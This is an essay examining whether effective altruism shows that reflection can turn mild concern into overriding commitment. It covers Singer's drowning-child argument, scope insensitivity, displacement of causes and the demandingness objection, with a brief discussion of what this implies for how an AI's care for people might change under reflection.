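# Effective altruism as a case of reflection turning mild concern into overriding commitment

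## What is effective altruism, and what is it taken to show?

Effective altruism is both a project and a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Scholars at Oxford first formalized the idea around 2010. Its supporters have since helped pay for about 500 million malaria nets, campaigned to get hens out of cages, and helped create the field of AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems further human values. The movement has tens of thousands of supporters in more than 70 countries, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on its main website.

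The same introduction lists four principles. Scope sensitivity means letting the size of a benefit guide the choice between ways of helping. Impartiality means giving no extra weight to people because they live nearby or resemble the giver. A "scout mindset" is a readiness to find out what is true and change one's mind. Recognising trade-offs means accepting that money given to one cause cannot go to another. Philosophers call the moral core of these principles impartial beneficence, which means helping wherever help does most good, regardless of closeness or group. By contrast, *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) describes ordinary concern as nearsighted, because it favours those close to the giver in space, time and species. Ordinary concern also grows little or not at all as the number of those affected grows, which is known as scope insensitivity.

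The definition does not require any particular amount of time or money. According to the website, anyone who applies the principles is taking part, however little they want to give. So someone can call themselves an effective altruist without having made a large commitment.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, developed largely within the movement. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future are the most important feature of our choices today. Not every effective altruist accepts longtermism. In practice, it usually leads to work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

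### How the movement grew

Effective altruism's central argument came decades before its organisations. In a 1972 paper, the moral philosopher Peter Singer held that distance makes no difference to what we owe a person in danger, and that a child dying abroad has the same claim on us as one drowning in a nearby pond. A hostile essay in The New Atlantis calls the drowning child the movement's Magna Carta, and quotes Scott Alexander, a blogger prominent in the movement, who also puts the scenario at its core.

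Researchers at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, look for the health and development programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. They estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. Governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one life at home. Even a donor who cares only a little about strangers can find that gap hard to ignore.

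Singer's ideas also led Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, to commit a large part of his income to effective charities in 2009. According to Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income*, Ord then set up the organisation with his wife, Bernadette Young, and the philosopher William MacAskill to encourage others to do the same. Its 10% Pledge is a public promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Giving What We Can (2024) counts 23 founding members, and Singer was among the first to sign. MacAskill dates the founding of 80,000 Hours to October 2011. It advises people on how to do good with their careers and is named after the number of hours in a typical working life. The phrase "effective altruism" dates only from 2012, when, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, staff of the two groups needed a name for what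 they were doing as they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The turn to existential risk was gradual. By 2014, researchers in the movement were warning of a large pandemic, and that year the book *Superintelligence* brought the case for AI alignment to a wide readership. In 2016 the funder now called Coefficient Giving became the largest backer of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies how governments should respond to pandemics. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours would put its new effort into artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Its staff chose this because they thought companies might plausibly build such AI by 2030.

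Donations have shifted towards longtermism less than the careers advice has. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated that about half of the money that effective-giving organisations moved in 2025 went to global health, about 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks and about 10% to animal welfare. These are the movement's main cause areas, its term for the broad problems that members give money to or work on. Without the two largest organisations, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, global health still received roughly 40% and catastrophic risks 20%. Someone who looked only at the history of the movement's ideas would greatly overestimate how far its donors have turned to longtermism.

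### Its size and money in 2026

The movement's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of its leading backers, was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes then declined moderately for two years. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report in *CEA is growing again* that engagement rose by 20–25% in 2025. In its most recent count, Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* lists 11,476 people who have made a lifetime pledge to give at least a tenth of their income.

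Funding has grown faster than membership. Moore put the total for 2025 at about $2 billion, up from about $1.2 billion the year before. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and forecasts near or above $1 billion for 2026 in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Only a little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Because a large part of the movement's money reflects the values of one couple, the totals are a poor measure of how many people changed, though they are a good measure of the movement's reach.

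Much larger sums may follow. The seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued at $112 billion at the price of its stock market debut in November. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. Moore reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the 10% Pledge as a student. The philosopher and columnist Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, points out that Amodei denies any current affiliation with the movement.

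### Reflection, amplification and displacement

Suppose a woman gives $50 a year to the dog shelter in her town. When she asks herself why, she answers that the dogs suffer and cannot help themselves. Then she reads that about 1,400 times as many animals pass through factory farms in the United States as through pet shelters, yet the shelters receive around $5 billion a year while advocacy against factory farming gets $97 million. Her reason for helping the dogs applies to hens too, and she can find no principle that justifies caring about dogs but not hens. After some weeks of discomfort, she starts giving $2,000 a year to a campaign against battery cages and, to afford it, stops giving to the shelter.

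Her reflection that evening consisted of examining her own values by argument and revising them to be consistent and better informed. It led to amplification, an increase through reflection in the weight that a concern has in someone's choices. By the crude measure of money, her concern for animals grew fortyfold. It also led to displacement, since the dogs now get $50 less. In displacement, the original object of a concern loses support because the reasoning that enlarged the concern also leads the person to a larger or cheaper object.

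She may still love spaniels and feel almost nothing for hens. Feeling more about something, judging it more important and acting on it are different changes, and any of them can happen without the others. A person can cry at a documentary about factory farming and eat chicken the same night, or sincerely believe that factory farming is the worst thing in the world and never donate. Someone else may donate every month because a colleague signed her up, and have hardly thought about the cause.

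Effective altruists mostly aim to change judgement and action rather than feeling. If scope insensitivity is as common as psychologists find, they have to, because a feeling that is barely stronger for a thousand children than for one is no guide to where to send money. Schubert and Caviola report that most people prioritise causes they find personally meaningful even after learning that others are more effective, and that shared norms support this, since most people treat charity as a matter of taste. The New Atlantis essay argues that empathy, guilt and the accident of noticing a problem carry information about what a person is well placed to do. That may be right about a neighbour in trouble, but it is less help with malaria in a country the donor has never visited, where the donor has no such feeling to go on. Amplification, as defined here, concerns weight in choices, so a person's report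 that they feel no more strongly than before does not count against it.

### The claim and what would test it

Effective altruism is supposed to show that reflection can turn mild concern into overriding commitment. That inference requires three things to be true: people began with only slight concern for strangers, animals or future generations; argument increased that concern; and the increased concern governed their major choices about money and work. Any one of these could be false even if the other two were true.

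Evidence that people began with slight concern would have to come from before they met the arguments. It would show modest gifts, mostly to causes close to home, and no special interest in distant strangers. If most members had already been vegetarians, aid volunteers or heavy givers, the claim that they began with slight concern would be false. The general public does seem to give modestly and close to home. Americans give about $500 billion a year to charity, roughly 2% of gross domestic product, and 23% of them volunteer, according to figures cited by Schubert and Caviola. Little of this goes to the distant recipients whom effective altruists favour. But the people who joined may never have been typical of the public. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, recalls a car ride with Amodei when both were doctoral students, in which they discussed which charitable causes could do the most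 good. An argument might have just persuaded them, or they might have cared all along, and the story fits both possibilities equally well.

The best test of whether argument enlarged people's concern would be an experiment that presents the argument to some people at random, presents something else to the rest, and compares what both groups give years later. Without such an experiment, the direction of change is still informative. The arguments predict that a donor might move from a local food bank to malaria nets and then to pandemic prevention, which a warm temperament alone does not predict. The claim would be doubtful if a comparison group changed just as much, or if members typically joined through friends or jobs and learned the reasons afterwards. Stock relays a hint of such pressures in the recollection of a former Anthropic employee, who was asked in his job interview about committing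 two-thirds of his equity to charity and could not tell whether the offer depended on his answer. The scholarly encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism* observes that many members base their donations very closely on the recommendations of evaluators such as GiveWell, so a donor's own reflection may stop at accepting the aim. Schubert and Caviola, who favour the movement, conclude that moral arguments probably do not persuade everyone but may persuade those with a prior leaning towards it.

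Evidence that the concern governed large choices would include giving away a substantial share of income, leaving one career for another, keeping the commitment for ten years, and sometimes putting it ahead of comfort or ambition. Lapsed promises would count against the claim, and Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found people dropping out of the pledge faster than its staff had previously estimated. Choices that required no sacrifice would also count against it. An engineer who always wanted to work on AI, and is then persuaded that this is the best thing to do, has given up very little. Stock raises a version of this worry, that a utilitarian can often convince himself that what suits him serves the general good. The Anthropic founders' promises are so far evidence of judgement more than of action, and many of the company's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares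 until spring 2027.

The case matters for AI because some researchers expect an AI trained on human data to care slightly about people, and they ask whether that care would grow, persist or vanish as the AI examined its values. Effective altruists are one of the few groups in whom something comparable may have happened. If members cared a great deal from the start, they are weak evidence about an agent that cares only slightly. If friends and a sense of belonging produced the commitment, an AI reasoning by itself might not follow the same path, however good the arguments. And if members rarely acted on their commitments, even an AI that came to judge people very important might do little for them. Displacement is a separate worry, because people could end up in the position of the dogs at the shelter even if every part of the claim about effective altruists is true.

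## How does argument turn a small concern for strangers and animals into a large one?

Effective altruists start from a nearby case where almost everyone already thinks they should help. They argue that distance is no reason to treat faraway cases differently, and many say the same of species. If faraway cases still stir less feeling, they attribute this to human emotions having evolved in small groups. The next step is to multiply the concern for one individual by the number in the same position, compare what different kinds of help cost, and act on the answer even if one's feelings never match it. A person can begin with only mild concern and reach this conclusion, but they have to accept every step, and critics have objected to each one.

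### The child in the pond

Singer wrote *Famine, affluence, and morality* (1972) during a crisis that had left nine million refugees from East Bengal destitute. He imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, and argued that a passer-by ought to wade in because muddy clothes are a trivial loss next to a child's death. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) describes putting a version of the case to students, in which helping would also make them miss their first class of the day. They agree unanimously that they would be obliged to help. Students are likely to agree with their ethics professor, but it is hard to imagine anyone defending the choice to walk on.

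The argument that Singer builds on this case has four premises, which *Study Guide Peter Singer's Famine, Affluence, and Morality* sets out along these lines:

1. It is very bad when people suffer or die for want of food, shelter or medicine.
2. By giving to effective charities instead of buying things for ourselves, we can prevent some of this.
3. Many of the things we buy have no moral significance, so we could go without them and lose nothing that matters morally.
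4. If we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

It follows that we ought to give the money away. On this view, someone who buys a fashionable coat instead has done something wrong, not just passed up a chance to be generous. The pond example supports premise 4 because the premise explains why the passer-by must wade in. The same premise applies equally to a refugee in Bengal.

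Premise 4 is the moderate version of Singer's principle. The strong version says we ought to prevent something bad unless doing so would mean sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. Suppose a father could pay either for several years of violin lessons for his daughter or for enough malaria nets to save a child's life. The lessons plausibly have some moral significance, so the moderate version lets him choose them, but the strong version does not, because missing out on the violin is a much smaller loss than a death. Singer thinks the strong version is correct, but he put forward the moderate one to show that even a principle few could deny would change how people in rich countries live.

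The philosopher John Arthur pointed out that the moderate version leaves readers to decide for themselves what is morally significant, so someone who sincerely thinks that dressing well matters can keep spending as much as before on clothes. In a later postscript, which Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints with the essay, Singer concedes that the moderate version makes the duty too easy to avoid. But he still thinks it applies to most people, since most will admit to spending a good deal on things that do not matter by their own standards.

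Another objection is that the child in the pond has only one possible rescuer, whereas the refugees have millions. If £5 from everyone in a donor's circumstances would feed and house all the refugees, the objection goes, the donor owes no more than £5. Singer replies that the others are not going to pay, so £5 from the donor is not enough. Similarly, a passer-by at the pond would owe the child no less if other people were standing around doing nothing.

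### Removing distance and species

Singer argues in his essay that it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a stranger ten thousand miles away. He allows that people often know better what a neighbour needs, which is a reason to help nearby when that works better. But he thought relief organisations with expert observers on the ground had largely removed this reason. Distance might still be a rough sign of where help will work, but charity evaluators can check that directly.

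Most people who refuse this step do so because of special ties. A mother who saves her own son before two strangers does so because he is her son, not because he is closer. Singer replies in the postscript that looking after one's own is useful because human altruism is so limited, but that it is a secondary rule, which evils as extreme as starvation override. Many people who are otherwise sympathetic will not go that far.

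Effective altruists may not have to reject special ties, because these ties justify less partiality than they first seem to. They give a mother reason to favour her son, her friends and perhaps her colleagues, but not to favour a stranger in Leeds over one in Lahore, and most charity goes to strangers anyway. Many effective altruists keep an inner circle of family and friends and try to treat everybody outside it alike.

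A patriot can answer that fellow citizens are not quite strangers, since they share laws, taxes and a history. Whether this justifies spending at home depends on how much more a compatriot counts. Malaria nets save lives so much more cheaply than rich countries' governments do at home that a compatriot's life would have to count for more than 180 times a foreigner's before spending at home did more good with the same money.

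Effective altruists extend the reasoning to animals through Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives equally strong interests the same weight, whoever has them. If a child's pain is a reason to help her wherever she lives, it is hard to see why an equal pain should count for nothing because a pig feels it. The principle still allows treating pigs and children differently, since a pig has no interest in learning to read. A shrimp may have far less capacity for suffering or enjoyment than a person, in which case one shrimp would count for very little.

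Equal consideration rules out ranking animals by how useful or appealing people find them, which is roughly what most people do. In a 2021 study, people felt about as obliged to show moral concern for dogs as for strangers from their own country, and more obliged to show it for dogs than for foreigners. They felt less obliged to show it for animals farmed for food than for wild ones.

Someone can insist, without contradiction, that being human matters in itself, but they then have to explain why species matters morally when nationality doesn't. The usual answers, such as language and reasoning, are abilities that newborn babies lack. Doubting that shrimp feel anything is easier to defend, because it disputes a fact and not the principle. Effective altruists themselves disagree about this. Most include all vertebrates and worry about at least some invertebrates, while at the extremes one excludes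 chimpanzees and another worries about bacteria.

### Whether to trust the weaker feeling

Few people who accept all this feel as much for a stranger abroad as for a child in front of them. In *On caring*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (2014) explains why they should not expect to. Soares thinks that human feelings of care suit a world of about 150 people and cannot register billions. Soares calls this faculty the care-o-meter and holds that everybody's is broken. In Soares's view, prominent altruists have learned not to trust their care-o-meters, which are no bigger than anyone else's.

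An evolutionary explanation of this kind discredits more than Soares wants. The pang at the sight of a drowning child evolved too, so the explanation gives no reason to treat the strong feeling as the correct measure and the weak one as the error. Take someone who would give $100 to a beggar they pass in the street, and also $100 in total to relieve a billion poor people they will never meet. They could make their concern consistent by multiplying $100 by a billion and concluding that the billion deserve far more than the giver owns. They could also make it consistent by dividing $100 by a billion, valuing each person at a hundred-thousandth of a cent, and walking past the beggar. Contempt for the neighbouring tribe also evolved in small groups, and nobody thinks that is a reason to scale it up.

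Defenders of multiplying sometimes reply that feelings about people close by are better informed. When we get to know someone, we usually discover reasons to wish them well, such as their jokes or their dread of hospitals, and those reasons existed before we knew of them. Indifference to strangers would then be a kind of ignorance. But knowledge explains only a little of how much people care about one another. A father can love a child he has not yet met, and many couples care less about each other the longer they are married.

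A better reply appeals to what people want to feel. Many people who seldom help strangers wish they were the sort of person who did, and far fewer of those who do help wish they cared less. For anyone who wishes to care more, that wish settles whether to multiply or divide. Reflection therefore enlarges a slight concern only if the person endorses it. Someone who regarded the concern as a nuisance could reason just as carefully and end up with less of it.

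### Multiplying by the number affected

A well-known study suggests that feelings hardly respond to numbers at all, which is why multiplication can make a large difference. In 1991, researchers asked shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta to fill in a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. Each shopper received one of three versions at random, with the number of birds killed each year given as about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The shoppers wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, for nets to keep the birds out.

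| Birds saved each year | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

These figures come from the 855 people left after the researchers dropped protest answers, blanks and implausibly large sums. A hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by $8, and direct comparisons of the three sets of answers found no statistically significant difference. One common explanation is that people picture a single exhausted, oil-soaked bird, whatever the number. Another is that they are paying for the satisfaction of having helped, which is the same for a large problem as for a small one.

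In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), the economist Richard Carson attributes the problem more to the survey questions. He counts over 30 tests that used separate groups of respondents, and argues that good survey design can generally avoid the problem. For example, respondents may think in different units from the researchers. The bird questionnaire also gave percentages, describing 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the 8.5 million on the migration route, and 200,000 as about 2%. For shoppers who thought in percentages, every version described a loss of about 2% or less, which may be why the three groups gave such similar answers.

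In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson (2012) contrasts good surveys with the popular image of a researcher stopping people in a shopping mall. The survey Carson helped write after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill was 39 pages long, not counting maps and photographs. Both sides had an interest in the answer. Exxon sponsored research that found such surveys unreliable, and the lead researcher on the bird study testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies. The state of Alaska paid for Carson's survey, which estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill.

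Other surveys do find that people will pay more for a larger benefit. According to Carson, Toronto residents would pay 50% more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one small part of it. Norwegians offered 1,869 kroner to avoid a very large oil spill and 1,086 to avoid a small one. In a survey about the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water, people offered about four times as much when the risk was 600 times as high. None of these increases is close to proportional, and Chung (2025), writing on how to value the Amazon rainforest, still calls the lack of proportion a persistent challenge.

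These survey results aren't necessarily a problem for economists. Carson points out that the standard test checks only whether people will pay more for more of a good, not how much more they should pay. A household that offers $80 for 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 a year to offer for 200,000. The surveys are good evidence that feelings are a poor guide to the size of a problem, but they are not evidence that a hundred times as many birds matter a hundred times as much, which is a moral claim that has to be defended on moral grounds.

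One objection is that concern should level off as the number in danger grows. *Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity* quotes a 2009 reply to admirers of the bird study, in which Wei Dai asks how much you would pay to see a typical film once, and how much to see it 100 times. Nobody thinks it a mistake to offer less than 100 times as much for the repeats, and the same might be true of saving lives. The usual answer is that a film is valuable for what it gives the viewer, and a tenth viewing gives less than the first, while a rescue is valuable for what it gives the one in danger, and the tenth bird has as much to lose as the first. This answer works only for people who value the rescue apart from how it makes them feel, and Dai goes on to ask whether people do.

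A subtler objection is that each extra bird matters less when there are already many. Suppose the value of a population grows with the square root of its size. With 8.5 million birds on the route, losing 2,000 lowers the square root by about 0.34, and losing 200,000 lowers it by about 34.5, so the larger loss is still about 100 times as bad. One donor can save only a tiny fraction of the population, and over so small a range the value of the birds saved is almost proportional to their number. The objection would work only if concern leveled off with the number that this particular donor had saved, and that looks more like concern for the donor's own record than for birds.

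Concern for shrimp could instead have a ceiling. In a discussion of *It's Better To Save Infinite Shrimp From Torture Than To Save One Person*, a reader asks what is wrong with valuing any number of shrimp at no more than five years of healthy human life. This view is consistent, but it would make it right to torture any number of shrimp to give one person six more healthy years. The essay's author makes a similar complaint about valuing each shrimp at next to nothing, which would permit torturing a number of shrimp with ten million digits to prolong one life by a second. Some people will accept these results and keep their ceiling for shrimp, though few would want one for children.

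### Daniel and the oiled birds

Soares illustrates the multiplication with Daniel, an invented college student whom a fundraiser stops in the street shortly after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Daniel imagines standing on a beach where volunteers are washing birds but cannot reach them all. Three minutes of washing would probably save a young bird at his feet, and he would give the time or pay $3 for someone else to do it. He decides he would feel the same about a bird he could not see. Many thousands of birds need washing, so he multiplies, and realises with growing horror that his concern for them is worth at least two months of hard work or $50,000.

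Soares does not give the number of birds, but $50,000 at $3 each comes to about 16,700. At three minutes each, washing them would take about 830 hours. To finish in two months, Daniel would have to wash birds for nearly 14 hours a day without a day off. At 40 hours a week, he would need almost five months. The money and time figures do not quite match, but Soares offers both as minimums, so the mismatch does not weaken the reasoning.

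The $3 is a bigger problem. Soares warns that feelings are unreliable for large numbers, yet trusts Daniel's feeling about one bird, which Daniel found by picturing a pathetic creature at his feet. The Atlanta shoppers who read about 2,000 birds offered 4 cents a bird. At that price, 16,700 birds are worth about $670, and at the price per bird offered by those who read about 200,000, about $7. The shoppers may have assumed that millions of other households would pay too, so their prices are probably too low for a bird that only Daniel will save. But Daniel cannot use the arithmetic to choose a starting price, and multiplying by the number of birds enlarges any error in that price along with his concern.

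### Does caring require the feeling?

Daniel does not feel 16,700 times worse than he did about the first bird, and Soares thinks nobody could. The essay compares caring to courage. Brave people do the right thing even when they are afraid, and people who care about the world can do the right thing even when their feelings don't match the size of its problems.

Feeling can be part of caring without measuring how much a person cares. Someone may object that if Daniel feels nothing extra for the last 16,000 birds, he does not care about them, and the gauge that Soares calls broken is accurate. The objection has some force, since most people would doubt that a man loved his wife if he had never felt anything for her and looked after her only because of a calculation. But a nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for the last patient and still turn him as gently as she turned the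 first.

One critic, replying to Soares, objects on other grounds. The critic finds a child's death from a preventable disease far more tragic than an 80-year-old's peaceful death in their sleep, and so doesn't count deaths as equal units to add up. The critic also has no strong feeling for people who might exist one day, and sees doing good as only one of the things worth doing with a life. Mathematics, novels, music and travel could each fill a lifetime and leave more to do, but nobody thinks that is a reason to give up the others. The critic therefore thinks it is all right to give now and then, when somebody asks, even if that is a little inconsistent.

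The objection about unequal deaths does little to weaken the argument, because Daniel can give a child's death more weight and then multiply. The objection about other aims is much harder to answer, because multiplication can show that one outcome is far better than another without showing how much of a life should go to bringing it about. Soares also claims to have discovered how much Daniel "actually cares", so anyone can reply that they don't care in that way. Soares accepts this, and says that a good person need not share the essay's outlook. Singer would not accept that reply, because the pond argument concerns what people ought to do, and a passer-by ought to wade in even if they would rather do something else.

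### How the birds end up with nothing

After finding that he values helping oiled birds at $50,000, Daniel asks himself the same question about factory farming, hunger, disease, war and the future of humanity. The totals far exceed the money and time he has. When he reconsiders the first bird, he finds that he cannot spare three minutes for it. He values the bird no less than before, and believes the economy produces $3 goods that are worth less than a bird's life. But whatever he spends on birds he cannot spend on people who are starving, so he gives nothing to the charity with the clipboard.

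This is displacement, and with real prices it is hard to avoid. At about $5,500 a life, Daniel's $50,000 would pay for enough malaria nets to save about nine children. Saving one child costs as much as saving roughly 1,800 birds, so if he thinks a child matters more than 1,800 birds, the nets are the better use of his money. The same is true of every further $3 he gives, because his donations are too small to reduce malaria noticeably. If his concern for each cause levelled off as he gave, he would spread his money around and the birds would get some of it. But he counts the ten-thousandth individual as fully as the first, so everything goes to the best use. The same assumption that raised the birds' share from $3 to $50,000 now cuts it to zero.

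In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky considers a donor with $1 billion, who by this reasoning might have to spend all of it on a single global health programme. He works through the question in a dialogue between a utilitarian self and a non-utilitarian one, and admits to being conflicted. The conclusion is firmer for Daniel than for the billionaire, who might run out of lives that can be saved cheaply and have to move on to the next cause.

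Daniel is fictional, although Soares describes having gone through the same shift. In the story, Daniel comes to think the world's problems matter more than he had thought, but his change of mind has not yet helped anybody. Soares only hopes that Daniel will go on to discover effective altruism and start contributing.

Daniel's refusal to pay for the bird now is consistent with his earlier offer of $3, even though he measured his concern by what he would pay. When he settled on $3, he was comparing the bird only with other things he might buy for himself, not with a child. Helping the bird is still a better use of $3 than most of his purchases, but helping a child is better still.

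## How much can this reasoning demand of a person?

Daniel worked out which cause should get his money, but not how much of it he could keep. The pond argument doesn't specify an amount. It requires him to compare one purchase with one child's life, then repeat the comparison for the next purchase. Philosophers use the term "demandingness objection" for the complaint that such reasoning requires too much.

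### One salary, one child at a time

Suppose a bookkeeper named Ruth lives alone on $60,000 a year after tax. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life at about $3,500 with vitamin A supplements and $5,500 with malaria nets. Even at the higher figure, Ruth can save a child by giving up her summer holiday and a new sofa. She does, and has $54,500 left. She could save another child with the $5,500 she was going to spend on restaurants and clothes, so she gives that too.

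To make a third gift, she would have to give up piano lessons and the flights to see her sister. The moderate version of Singer's principle doesn't require her to give up anything morally significant, so she can stop here if she sincerely thinks the lessons and flights are morally significant. She has given $11,000 and saved two children, but another woman on the same salary might stop after saving one, or five. Singer thought that if people followed even this version, the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear.

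Under the strong version, Ruth may not stop giving, because missing her sister is not comparable to a death. She gives up the flights and the lessons, sells her car and moves into a shared flat. By the time she is living on $20,000, she has given $40,000, enough to save seven children. Giving another $5,500 would mean bad food and no heating, which is still not as bad as a child dying. Singer accepts that someone like Ruth should give until a further gift would cause her as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave her very near the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee.

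She would probably have to stop sooner, because a bookkeeper who is cold and hungry may lose her job. If $20,000 is the least Ruth can live on and keep working, giving away the rest for 40 years would save about 290 children, far more than one year of destitution would. She may keep the $20,000 only because it allows her to go on earning money to give, and if she could manage on $15,000, she would have to. The same reasoning applies to her time. Singer concludes that, as the world stands, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, short of wearing ourselves out.

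Ruth's past giving doesn't count in her favour, since she has to weigh only the next sacrifice against the next death. Someone could amend the principle to count the total. Sobel (2007), in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, credits the philosopher Garrett Cullity with stressing the difference between a single sacrifice and a recurring one. Suppose a woman walks to work past a pond where a child is drowning every morning. After 200 rescues, many people would forgive her for choosing another route, but fewer would forgive her for standing on the bank and watching. It is hard to say whether closing a charity's web page is more like taking the other route or watching from the bank.

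### Saints and their hobbies

Harriet Tubman escaped slavery, then went back to Maryland 13 to 19 times and brought out 70 to 300 people. Sobel (2020), in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, notes that she might have rescued a few more by going where escapes were easier instead of where she had family. Under consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, her choice seems open to criticism. Sobel has doubts about the demandingness objection, but grants that criticizing Tubman for this would be outrageous.

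A different worry is whether anyone should want to be as good as possible. Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, describes a person whose every action is as morally good as it can be, and is glad that neither she nor the people she most cares about are like this. Someone who spends all their time raising money for Oxfam is not reading Victorian novels or learning the oboe. Wolf argues that some of the qualities a saint has to do without are good ones, and that we are right to admire a great chef or comedian, so not wanting to be a saint need not be a selfish fondness for our own hobbies.

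Wolf denies that it is always better to be morally better, but she does not conclude that utilitarians are wrong about morality. She rejects the idea that saints are such dreary company that the world would be happier without them, because one well-rounded life adds very little happiness compared with what the same person could do for the starving. A utilitarian may keep up the oboe if it helps her to go on doing good, but she has to be ready to drop it when it stops helping, and Wolf doubts that anyone can love an instrument on those terms. On her view, Ruth can agree that another gift would be morally better and still have a good and not particularly selfish reason to keep her piano lessons.

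Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints, such as St Francis, fascinated nearly everyone who met them and had joys that other people never know. That may be true of St Francis, but a bookkeeper who works overtime and lives in a cold flat to donate more is unlikely to fascinate people in the same way.

Williams (1973) argues in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* that it is absurd to expect people to give up the relationships, causes or work they have built their lives around just because doing so would produce more good. For example, a man who has run a youth orchestra for 20 years might learn that its budget could save 30 children if spent elsewhere. A utilitarian would count his attachment to the orchestra as one satisfaction among others and conclude that the children's lives outweigh it. On Williams's view, asking him to give up the orchestra for that reason attacks his integrity,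 because other people's projects would then determine what he does, rather than his own convictions.

Sobel, extending an argument by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, replies that this complaint persuades us only when the project requires nothing worse than failing to help. If the orchestra played on stolen violins, nobody would think the conductor's integrity entitled him to keep them. Williams also allows that a cause can be a commitment. If someone has built her life around saving children, making her run the orchestra would be an attack on her integrity.

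### Counting oneself for more

Sobel describes a remedy from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who proposed letting people multiply the importance of their own interests by some number and then do whatever comes out best. Suppose Ruth judges that living on $5,500 less for a year would be as bad for her as losing a month of healthy life, while a child who dies of malaria loses 60 years, or 720 months. To justify keeping the money, she has to count her own interests more than 720 times as much as the child's. If the multiplier is only 100, she has to keep giving until losing the next $5,500 would be worse for her than losing about seven months of healthy life.

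A larger multiplier would let Ruth stop sooner, but Kagan saw that it would also let her do terrible things, because it applies to harm she causes as much as to harm she allows. If it lets her keep $5,500 rather than save a child's life, it also lets her kill a child to gain $5,500. Scheffler replied that consequentialists can find indirect reasons to be stricter about harms people cause, but Sobel does not think this rebuts the criticism. A separate rule against causing harm would solve the problem, but then the size of Ruth's sacrifice would no longer explain what she may do.

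Liam Murphy, another philosopher, thinks the real problem is unfairness. Ruth has to give so much because other people give so little, and on Murphy's view she owes only her fair share. For the Bengal refugees, that would have been the £5 that Singer thought was not enough. This limit is clear, and low enough for almost anyone to meet. But if two adults see two children drowning in a pond and one adult walks away, the other has done a fair share after pulling out one child. Hardly anyone would think it all right to leave the second child to drown.

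### Joe's kidney

Sobel's main criticism is that people who raise the demandingness objection consider only one person's loss. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die without one of them. Most people think morality would be too demanding if it required Joe to give her a kidney. But if it permits him to refuse, Sally will die, a much greater loss than Joe's would have been. Anyone who says only Joe has grounds for complaint must already believe that losses morality requires people to bear matter more than losses it allows them to suffer. Consequentialists deny this, so the objection gives them no new reason to change their minds.

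The same is true of money. If Ruth saves two children instead of seven, she keeps her flat and her piano, but five children die. *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that moderate views impose far greater losses on the worst-off than consequentialism imposes on the wealthy.

Defenders can say that Joe's sacrifice is special because he would have to impose it on himself. Sobel replies that a morality that told other people to take Joe's kidney by force would then demand less of him, though nobody would think it an improvement. The philosopher Fiona Woollard gives a better defence when she argues that morality should be something we can reasonably expect people to choose to follow. But ordinary morality also forbids Sally to take Joe's kidney by force, even though she will die without it, and no one calls that too demanding. To explain the difference,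 defenders have to assume that taking a kidney is much worse than withholding one.

Many people do believe that, and Sobel has not shown that they are wrong. They can still think that Joe may keep his kidney, and perhaps that Ruth may keep her money. But they need to argue directly for the difference between harming and not helping, because how much Joe or Ruth would lose cannot establish it.

### Two people who tried

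Tyler Alterman found effective altruism in 2013. In *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022), he recalls an article that used dead children as a unit of currency, at $800 each. He had little money but reckoned he could raise $800 in about two hours, the length of a film, and concluded that watching a film made him a murderer. At $5,500 a child, raising the money at the same rate would take about 14 hours.

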